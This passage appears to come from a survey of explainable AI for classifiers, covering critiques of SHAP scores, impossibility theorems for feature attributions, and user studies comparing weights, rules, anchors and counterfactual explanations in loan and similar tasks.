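As with the earlier criticisms, one reply is that SHAP serves a different purpose. It explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction, and it does so correctly for the tree. SHAP also doesn't guarantee that x₂ gets a score of zero. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that a feature gets zero if it never changes the model's output for any input, but x₂ changes the output when x₁ = 0.

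Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) accept in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a difference between two measures need not be a problem, but they argue that an irrelevant feature plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. They prove that a smallest set of changes that alters the prediction never includes a change to such a feature, so acting on its high score wastes effort.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. A score of zero for x₁ is seriously misleading if the reader wants to know what could change the output, but not if the reader wants to know why the output is a quarter above average.

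Relevance also depends on which outputs count as the same. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose output is at least 1. At (1, 1), x₂ = 1 is now enough for approval by itself, because the output can then only be 1 or 3/2. Each feature is a sufficient reason, and the applicant would lose approval only if both changed, so the supposedly irrelevant x₂ matters exactly as much as x₁. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) treats outputs in the same tree as equal if they differ by no more than 0.5. Taken literally, this also makes x₂ relevant, because 3/2 then counts as equal to 1, although the paper treats them as different.

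The logical definitions also treat inputs that never occur, such as a large Lending Club loan with a tiny installment, the same as real ones. Unless extra constraints exclude such inputs, a sufficient reason might include a condition that is needed only because of them.

### A corrected score

The critics' remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes what it divides. Instead of the average output, each set of features gets

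v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the decision, and 0 if not

In the two-feature tree, a set is sufficient exactly when it contains x₁. Adding x₁ therefore always raises v from 0 to 1 and adding x₂ never does, so the corrected score is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. For the orchid, the scores are 0.58 for "sympodial", 0.25 for "fragrant", and 0.08 each for "leaves" and "large".

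For the spam filter, the corrected scores improve on the ordinary ones, which were 2.5 and 3.5 at every threshold. At a threshold of 2, "free" now gets 0 and "prize" gets 1, as they should. But at thresholds of 1 and 5, both words get 0.5, so the scores are still the same for "or" and "and".

This follows from a theorem in the 2024 paper, which shows that assigning 1 to sets of features whose alteration can change the decision (change sets) gives the same scores as assigning 1 to sufficient sets. Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 swaps the sufficient reasons and the change sets, so the scores stay the same.

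Corrected scores can also be much harder to compute. Computing them is NP-hard for some logical circuits whose exact SHAP scores can be computed quickly. Létoffé and colleagues tried an alternative that needs less computation, applying SHAP to the yes/no question of whether the output is the same as in the case being explained. On six small trees from earlier work on SHAP's failures, ordinary SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified version never did. The modified version could still fail on other classifiers, because SHAP scores can also mislead when the output is only yes or no.

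### Comparing the rankings

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a tool for computing corrected scores for larger models. It estimates the Shapley values from random orders of the features and checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different output. The paper describes the resulting explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

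They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven data sets, using 50 cases from each (20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits) and giving both tools the same samples. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top of two rankings. If A₁ is the share of features in common in the top one, A₂ the share in the top two, and so on, then

overlap = A₁/2 + A₂/4 + A₃/8 + A₄/16 + A₅/32

Identical rankings therefore score 0.97, or 0.94 for iris, which has only four features. The overlap cannot reach 1 with these settings, although the 2025 paper calls it surprising that it never does.

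The table gives the average overlap when features are ranked by the absolute value of their SHAP scores. The last column gives the average overlap for two random rankings, which follows from the formula and the number of features.

| Data set | Model | Features | Average overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
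| Corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DNA | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

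The two tools' rankings are related but often differ a lot. This is a fairer summary than "essentially no correlation", the conclusion of both the 2025 paper and Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview. Their conclusion fits MNIST and perhaps Coil2000, but not iris or Mux6, and the overlap was above the random level on all ten of the other data sets.

Corral and Mux6 provide the best test. Each has six yes/no features, so there are only 64 possible inputs. The samples contained nearly all of them, which makes nuSHAP's check of sufficiency almost exact. The average overlap was moderate, but for individual cases it fell as low as 0.12 on Corral and 0.32 on Mux6. SHAP's ranking can therefore be quite far from the logical one even when sampling doesn't explain the difference. On MNIST, nuSHAP had only about 2,900 sampled images for 784 pixels. A set of pixels may appear sufficient there only because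 the sample contains no counterexample, so the lack of overlap could come from either tool.

Logic-based scores can disagree with each other, which makes low overlap with them weaker evidence against SHAP. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) compares two such scores on ten data sets. One counts how often a feature appears in sufficient reasons, giving more weight to short ones. The other measures how many decision-changing inputs are ruled out by keeping the feature fixed. The average overlap between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.79 across the data sets. On a vehicle data set, SHAP overlapped more with each score (0.30 and 0.36) than the two scores did with each other (0.18).

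## How much can an explanation of one decision reveal about the classifier?

The misleading scores in earlier sections came from classifiers that researchers had picked or built, so they could be rare exceptions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit on using the importance scores for one decision to predict how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. If the model could be any neural network of reasonable size, SHAP and integrated gradients do not guarantee a better prediction than guessing.

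The researchers set this up like a medical test with two possible results. Suppose an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their approval score. Two numbers describe how well someone can answer from the importance scores:

- Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when a higher income would raise the approval score.
- Sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when a higher income would lower it.

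Both are worst cases, so each is the lowest probability over all the models of that kind. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and always answering "raise" gives 100% and 0%. No method of using the importance scores guarantees a better combination of the two percentages.

The theorem covers every importance method that is complete (its scores add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear. Linear means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

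The result also depends on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include at least one case outside the range of values that the applicant is asking about. Second, for each behavior in question, the class of possible models must include one that behaves that way inside this range and follows straight lines outside it. Moderately large networks with rectified linear units meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the effect of a change.

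### Two models with the same score

Suppose the approval score depends only on income, the applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is a person who earns £60,000. Two models give these approval scores, with straight lines in between:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 45 | 55 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £35,000 | 55 | 45 |
| £60,000 (the baseline) | 40 | 40 |

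Completeness requires the importance of income to be 50 − 40 = 10 in both models. But earning £5,000 more would raise the applicant's score by 5 points under model A and lower it by 5 points under model B.

Someone who sees only the 10 and answers "lower" with probability h will do so for both models. Model A then limits their specificity to at most 1 − h, and model B limits their sensitivity to at most h, which proves the theorem.

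The general proof works in the same way. In a model that adds up one function per feature, completeness and linearity give

score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The proof lets fⱼ follow any curve near the applicant's value, then changes the slope of the line outside this range until the average gives the required importance score. Any behaviour near the applicant is therefore compatible with any importance score. For example, if both models gave the person earning £60,000 a score of 70, the importance of income would be −20, even though neither model would have changed near £30,000. The construction works for every applicant, including those far from the decision boundary.

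Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to a study of clinical trials. The study took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem does not fit this case exactly, because it assumes continuous features, and a trial either applies a criterion or does not. However, the yes/no feature A₃ in an earlier section had a score of zero and could still reverse the decision on its own.

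### Simple models

Worst cases can be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. One result concerns models of the form axⁿ − x, which are too simple for the main theorem. Here n is at least 2 and a is a random number from a bell curve around 0. When the case to explain is x = 1 and the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the importance score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models, meaning it is negative when a slightly higher x would raise the output, or positive when it would lower it.

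If a model outputs x² − x, and half the baseline cases have x = 0.9 and half have x = −0.9, the average output over the baseline is 0.81. The output at x = 1 is 0, so x gets a score of −0.81, even though increasing x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11. With this baseline, the score has the wrong sign for about 31% of the models with n = 2.

The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the published statement of the result omits this condition. Without it, the share of models for which the sign is wrong can be tiny. If every baseline case has x = 0.9, for example, the sign is wrong for only about 1% of the same models.

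### Trained networks

The experiments used eight standard data sets, five of them tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of them images. For each data set, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained twenty cases per network. They asked two questions about a feature:

- Would raising it increase the output more than lowering it?
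- Does the output react to it unusually strongly?

To find the right answers, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on the altered cases.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

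Part of the failure on the question about direction probably comes from the researchers taking a high score as a sign that raising the feature would increase the output. In a linear model, a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value gets a negative SHAP score, even though raising it would increase the output. Someone who follows the sign will be wrong in roughly half the cases, but can work out the right direction every time if they also know the feature's average.

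The results for integrated gradients fit this account, since they were generally worse when the baseline was the average than when it was each feature's lowest value in the data, which no case can fall below. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about trained networks. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it holds even when the reader knows both the case and the baseline.

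### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then run the model on altered cases. For example, a user can test whether a feature affects the output within a certain range by trying random values in that range. This test is reliable if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, because a large change then cannot be confined to a tiny interval that the random values miss. The same limit does not make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable. The outputs of models A and B never change by more than one point per £1,000, yet both models get the same importance score.

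The number of times the user must run the model grows exponentially with the number of features checked together, so checking one feature takes far fewer runs than checking several. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender or an auditor can follow this advice, but a refused applicant usually has no way to run the lender's model.

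### What makes an explanation informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised on 30 November 2026, extends the question to anchors and counterfactuals. It examines what an explanation lets people rule out that the output alone does not.

Let F be the class of models that the recipient considers possible, and x₀ the case to explain. Then

- F_predict contains the models in F that give x₀ the same output as the real model
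- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation is also correct.

Each model gives a list of outputs for n other cases drawn at random. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample for which F_explain allows fewer such lists than F_predict. Otherwise, the explanation rules out nothing the model could have done on other cases.

An explanation that only repeats the output is true but uninformative. The gradient of a decision tree is also true but uninformative, though less obviously. It is zero almost everywhere because the tree's output is flat between its cut-offs. A zero gradient rules out only trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's value, and moving that cut-off slightly gives another tree with the same outputs for the sampled cases.

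The main results are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP scores | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
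| Anchor with 100% precision | – | A tree, even if its depth is unlimited |
| Any counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth or, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score, a function that changes at a limited rate |
| Closest counterfactual | – | A tree, even if its depth is unlimited, or a continuous function |

Gradients fail because a smooth function can have any slope at one point and behave in any way a short distance away. This is true even if the recipient knows that the model is almost exactly linear, because a tiny ripple can have a steep slope. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the gradient as reliable for very small changes, which is consistent with this failure. A differentiable model always has some range in which its gradient is a good guide, but the gradient does not show how wide that range is.

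SHAP fails for a different reason. Its scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. If every feature is continuous, randomly chosen cases share none. A deep enough tree can put each of those cases in its own small region, assign that region any output, and adjust outputs elsewhere to restore the average, all without changing the scores. Even additive models have this problem, because if a feature's curve can jump freely, its value for the applicant does not constrain its value nearby.

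Real applicants do share exact values, for example when two people have never missed a payment, so the proof does not carry over directly to most loan data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* shows that SHAP is informative if the model divides each feature into a fixed number of bands and gives the same output to everyone in the same combination of bands. But in a version of this setup where two features always have equal values and the average output is zero, SHAP is again uninformative, because its scores depend on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur.

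The positive results are also weaker than they sound. A tree with at most K levels of tests has at most 2ᴷ different outputs. If the sampled cases take up all of these outputs, the tree has none left to match the explanation as well. With a limit of 20 levels, this argument requires about a million sampled cases. "Informative" means only that an explanation rules out some behaviour, which may have little to do with what the applicant wants to know.

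### Exceptions to anchors

An anchor with precision below 100% fails on trees of unlimited depth just as SHAP does, even though it describes a whole region rather than listing scores. Suppose applicants learn from an anchor that the lender refuses 95% of people with incomes below £30,000. The exceptions could be anywhere in this group. For any sample, a deep enough tree can approve every member of the group in it by using boxes so small that together they contain less than 5% of the group.

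This cannot happen with a perfect anchor. If the lender refuses everyone in the group, the recipient can rule out every model that approves a sampled member, however deep the tree. The sufficient reasons in the previous section have no exceptions either, but they fix features at exact values. A reason that fixes income at £28,417 applies to almost nobody else, so it would have to state a range to be informative in this sense.

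The definition is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. If the lender's model is already fixed, and the 95% is correct for real applicants, a random person who meets the rule has a 95% chance of refusal, which the recipient may well want to know. In a random sample of 100 such people, the lender would almost certainly refuse at least one, but under the definition it is still possible that all 100 are approved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* leaves a version based on high probability to future research. The theorem therefore means that 95% anchors guarantee nothing about any particular other applicant, though they can still be useful.

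### Counterfactuals and the nearest case

A counterfactual reveals more about the classifier if the method guarantees that it is the closest one. Wachter and colleagues describe an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have been approved at £45,000; assume that income is the only feature. If £45,000 is guaranteed to be the closest income that would be approved, the applicant also knows that the lender would refuse every income between £30,000 and £45,000. Without that guarantee, the lender might approve an income of £40,000. In either case, the applicant doesn't learn which incomes above £45,000 would be approved, and the lender might refuse £46,000.

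Most programs cannot give this guarantee, because they search for a close case without proving that none is closer. An exact search is possible for some models, such as the single decision trees that REASONX can handle without a surrogate.

An ordinary counterfactual can become informative if the lender also gives the counterfactual's score and a limit on how fast scores change. Suppose the applicant would clear the threshold by 4 points with an income of £45,000, and the score never changes by more than 2 points per £1,000. Then any income from £43,000 to £47,000 would also be enough.

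Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem. The negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explained cases, as do those for imperfect anchors that do not overlap. This is because a sufficiently complex model can satisfy each explanation with a small adjustment in a different place.

### Rankings that change after retraining

Lenders also retrain their models, and the ranking of features may change when they do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. They define these terms as follows:

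- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for it is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for all models.
- It is complete if it has no ties, which is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.

The theorem assumes that one possible model gives income a higher importance score than debt and another does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one model. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program. The proof is correct but does little more than spell out the assumption. It does not involve correlation, so the conclusion would also hold for uncorrelated features whose order changed after retraining.

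The researchers also argue from correlation that such pairs of models must exist. They reason that if the training procedure treats two correlated features alike, each will rank above the other half the time, however weak their correlation. This conclusion also requires the two features to play the same role in the data. In the researchers' simulations, the order changed in about half of the comparisons between retrained models when both features had the same effect on the outcome, but it never changed when the correlation was 0.7 and the effects were 0.2 apart. For a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effects, one simulation gives a rate of 48% and another gives zero.

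Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They are right that rankings can be unstable, but their claim that correlated features are always ranked at random is too strong. They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

The theorem has little bearing on a single loan refusal because it concerns global importance across many models. A ranking for one model can easily be faithful and complete. The researchers suggest averaging the SHAP scores of, say, 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features matter in general, but if an applicant wants to know why one model refused the loan, the average mostly describes models that had no part in the decision.

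### What remains open for one trained model

All these theorems consider every model in a class, but a lender uses just one, and training on real data makes most of the class very unlikely. A network trained on loan records probably does not contain a separate tiny box for each of a hundred applicants. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory does not rule out help from the training data or the learning algorithm. They suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were often quite simple, which would explain why gradients sometimes did well on that data.

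However, the recipient of an explanation does not know which model produced it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* uses the class to represent this lack of knowledge. Real models can also be less regular than applicants expect. For example, the XGBoost credit model switched back and forth between approval and refusal as credit use fell. The theorems limit what an applicant can infer from an explanation, but the lender, who has the model, can still check a rule and state it correctly.

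Neither group of researchers measured how complex typical lending models are, so it is unclear how often the worst cases matter. A lender could make this question less important by reporting how far an explanation holds. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a range and a limit on how much the slope varies within that range. Suppose an applicant learns that the approval score rises by 2 points per £1,000 at their current income, and that this rate changes by at most 0.1 for each £1,000 within £5,000 of that income. Earning £5,000 more would then add between 8.75 and 11.25 points. If the applicant knew only the rate of 2 points, they could not be sure that earning £5,000 more would raise the score at all.

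## Do people understand a classifier better from weights or from rules?

People can fail to predict a classifier's decisions even when an explanation gives them enough information to do so. Researchers test whether people can use an explanation this way with two main tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts what the classifier will decide. In counterfactual simulation, the person picks a change to the case that would alter the decision.

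The linear lender from earlier sections refuses everyone above 10 risk points. Someone who knows how many points each feature adds can do the forward test by adding up an applicant's points and comparing the total with 10. The counterfactual test takes more work, because they must work out how far the total is from 10, choose a feature, and calculate how far to move it. Suppose another lender's only rule is "if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, refuse". The forward test then takes two comparisons, and moving either feature past its cut-off answers the counterfactual test. Rules therefore look easier in theory, but experiments have had mixed results.

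### Anchors against LIME

In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME's weights, using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One model predicted people's incomes, and another predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. The students looked through ten of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for ten new people. They predicted again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. Each student saw LIME explanations for one model and anchors for the other. In two further tasks, they predicted how a program would answer questions about a photograph. The explanations were of similar length, with up to five weights or five conditions.

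The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision here is the share of a student's answers that were right, and coverage is the share of cases that the student answered. After one explanation, the averages were:

| Task | Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
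| Income | Anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Re-arrest | LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| Re-arrest | Anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| First photograph | LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 |
| First photograph | Anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Second photograph | Anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster in all four tasks and clearly more precise in three. For the first photograph, LIME's precision was lower than the 61.5% that students achieved without an explanation. With a second explanation, LIME's precision on income rose to 89.9%, slightly above the 87.4% for anchors, but on re-arrest it fell to 72.9%, compared with 95.8% for anchors.

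Students with anchors were more precise partly because they answered less often. Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly 61 right answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 people for LIME on the income task, and 43 right answers and no wrong ones for anchors. By this calculation, LIME led to more right answers in every comparison, including those after a second explanation. Anchors are better if mistakes are serious, because their readers know when not to guess. The readers of importance scores in Xuan and colleagues' study often did not know this.

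*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a classifier's output for tabular data, and a method that shows typical examples helped in counterfactual tests. Anchors had no clear benefit in either kind of test.

Other studies also conflict. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites one study in which linear weights helped people edit a text to change its classification, and a large study in which people found decision trees easier to interpret than logistic regression.

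### Seven ways to read an explanation

To find out why results differ so much, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while using both kinds of explanation. A neural network used six features to sort either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that the students could not rely on what they already knew about wine or mushrooms.

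The weights were a table with a factor for each feature. Multiplying each value by its factor and adding up the results (plus a constant) gives a total, and the class depends on whether the total is above or below zero. The rules were a decision tree. The students used seven strategies:

| Test | Explanation | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiplied the most important values by their factors and estimated whether the total was above zero |
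| Forward | Weights | Looked at which values were high or low and which class each favoured, without multiplying |
| Forward | Rules | Followed the tree from one test to the next |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculated how far a feature must move to bring the total across zero |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Moved an influential feature until the change felt large enough |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Moved a feature across a cut-off, usually at the first or last test on the path |
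| Counterfactual | Either | Repeated a change from an earlier case |

One student calculated from a total of 290 and a height factor of 90 that they had to reduce the height by a little over 3. Another lowered a wine's alcohol content to the minimum but found that its factor was too small to change the class.

In some trials, the students had to work without seeing the explanation. Those who remembered the tree could mix up its cut-offs, as one did by using 0.56 instead of 0.72. Those who had seen weights needed to remember much less, because knowing which features count for which class is often enough for a reasonable guess. But none of them could calculate the size of a change from memory.

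### When weights helped and when rules did

The main study had 340 online participants. Some saw weights, some saw rules, and some saw one or the other at random. Each person did 40 forward trials, learning the network's answer after each one, and then 40 counterfactual trials in which they could change one feature. The paper gives a total of 27,600 trials, slightly more than the 27,200 these figures imply. Participants saw the explanation in only some trials.

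The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, so the results describe only people who already understood the format, about half of those who took the test.

These were the significant differences between weights and rules:

| Test | Data | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Forward, from memory | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
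| Counterfactual | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the forward test. Both explanations agreed with the network in 90% of the cases, so a person who always applied them correctly would have scored 90%.

People used rules much less accurately from memory than with the tree in view. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, whereas people using weights did about as well either way. The advantage of weights in the forward test on wine therefore appeared only when people had to rely on memory. This matters more for a loan officer who has to judge many applications quickly than for an applicant who can reread a letter.

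Bin Rawshan and colleagues give two possible reasons why rules did better on the mushroom data: its relationships are less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. The study cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

People did worse in the counterfactual test than in the forward test. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the need to reason backwards, but the percentages are not directly comparable, because a random guess in the forward test is right half the time, while a random change to one feature may rarely alter the network's decision.

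Poor understanding may not fully explain the low score for rules on wine either. People who saw the tree made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past one of the tree's cut-offs. But as with LORE's rules for reversing a decision, the network's cut-off may be further away. A participant could therefore have followed the tree correctly and still got the answer wrong.

### Which strategies worked

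Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of the participants, called CoXAM, to estimate how well each strategy worked. It simulates people who forget parts of an explanation and choose strategies by weighing accuracy against time. After the researchers fitted it to each participant, its accuracy in the forward test was on average within about two percentage points of the participants' actual accuracy, but the match was less close in the counterfactual test.

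According to the model, people who read the weights did better on wine if they judged by high and low values (73.3%) than if they tried to calculate (48.1%). On mushrooms, they did better if they calculated (62.7% against 52.8%). The researchers attribute this difference to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder.

In the counterfactual test, simulated readers of rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials, although this was the least accurate strategy. Simulated people who had seen both formats mostly relied on the tree. In the forward test on the wine data, using the tree was slightly less accurate than judging by high and low values, but took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1.

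These figures are estimates because the researchers did not observe which strategy each of the 340 participants used. A different model of human memory might fit the same answers with a different mix of strategies.

### Two ways of writing a rule

The weights in this study were the coefficients of a linear model that approximates the whole network, not importance scores. The same weights therefore apply to every wine, and the sign of the weighted total gives the class. Unlike a list of SHAP values, this formula is a decision rule that readers can apply to a new case.

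The tree also differs from an anchor because it gives an answer for every case, while an anchor covers only the cases that meet its conditions. The study therefore compares two ways of writing a rule for the whole classifier, a formula and a tree. It is good evidence that people sometimes use a formula better than a tree, but it does not show that a list of SHAP values would have worked as well as the formula.

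Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to importance scores in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people line graphs, each with a heatmap marking the part that supposedly mattered to an AI system. The system was fictional, and the researchers set each graph's class themselves by adding either a peak or a valley to a random curve. The curves had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one.

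Each participant predicted the class of 20 graphs with feedback and then 20 without. The researchers varied how much of the highlighted region overlapped with the right part of the curve:

| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Even when the heatmaps highlighted exactly the right place, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the graphs correctly, and many others did little better than guessing. A perfect score may not have been possible, because the heatmaps included some noise to look realistic and a few graphs may have been ambiguous. But the rule was only "a peak is Class A and a valley is Class B", and most people did not discover it in 20 rounds of feedback.

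Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 could name the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them. Across all four groups, 23 people described the heatmap but not the curve beneath it.

Baer and colleagues did not give any participants the rule, so their study cannot show how much it would have helped. The study does show that people who know which parts of the input a classifier uses often fail to work out what pattern it detects there. People using real importance scores would also have to deal with errors in the scores. In this experiment, moving the heatmap by 30% of its width brought average accuracy close to guessing.

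### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement could come from the data. An ordinary tree needs five tests to express the "at least two of three" rule from an earlier section, but with weights a person only has to count to two. Suppose instead that a mushroom is poisonous if it is either tall and narrow or short and wide. A tree needs three tests to express this rule, but no pair of weights for height and width can express it. A study that uses only one data set may therefore measure how well each format suits that data set instead of how well people understand the format.

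Which format people understand better also depends on the task. The anchors study let people decline to answer, which favours an explanation with clear limits. Bin Rawshan and colleagues required an answer every time, so an explanation that supports a rough guess did better. On the wine data, the better format also depended on whether people could see the explanation while answering.

Length could also matter, although there is less evidence for this. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared trees that had two levels of tests with trees that had three, and formulas that had three weights with formulas that had six, and found no significant effect of length. All of these trees and formulas are short, so the results may not apply to explanations as long as the exact reasons for loan decisions in an earlier section.

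People who are shown both weights and rules have to work out how the two relate. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays rules and three sets of importance scores for the same model side by side. Three specialists tried the display, too few to support a firm conclusion, and the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to link the rules to the scores.

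### Understanding and liking

Many studies also ask people which explanation they prefer or how well they think they understand it. In the anchors study, preference mostly matched performance. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME, but they too were more precise with anchors.

In other studies, people's opinions were a poor guide to their understanding. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those with the least accurate heatmaps, who on average did hardly better than guessing. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct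 heatmaps, and even there the link was weak to moderate. People who receive a poor explanation are therefore unlikely to notice that they have misunderstood the system.

### Following wrong advice

A person can also understand an explanation and still make a bad decision by following the system when it is wrong. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or refuse eight loan applications after eight practice rounds. One group had no help, and another saw only a model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw this information together with one kind of explanation:

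- three similar applications
- a chart of SHAP values
- an anchor
- three altered applications with a different outcome, generated by DiCE.

Participants earned a small bonus whenever their decision matched the real one in the data. The study therefore measured how well people judged loans, not whether they could predict the model's output, which was already shown on the screen.

SHAP values did not significantly improve accuracy, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Counterfactual explanations came closest to a significant improvement, although people rated them harder to understand than SHAP values. In later exploratory analyses, people with counterfactuals relied more on the model and found the task easier when its prediction was right. But there was also a trend towards lower accuracy in those cases. These results are hard to reconcile, because relying on a correct prediction means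 making an accurate decision.

The researchers deliberately included three applications that the model got wrong. Averaged over the groups, 85% of people followed its advice on the one it wrongly approved with high confidence, and 72% and 73% followed it on the other two. Only 44% followed its advice on another application, which it correctly refused with low confidence. The stated confidence seems to have influenced people at least as much as the explanations did.

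*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* considers a different benefit, whether people later make better decisions without help. In this experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They did five tasks alone, then 14 that most did with a simulated AI system, then five more alone. Some saw an ordinary explanation that listed everything in favour of the system's choice. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which covered only the differences between the system's choice and the one most people would probably make.

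| Support during the 14 tasks | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the likely choice | 47% |

The difference between 47% and 39% was significant, so naming a suitable foil helped people learn. The advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant. The researchers measured learning immediately, so the benefit may not last. People also learned about choosing exercises rather than about how the system worked.

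People who made their own choice first, and then read why the system's was better, felt less competent than people who saw the likely choice from the start, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned.

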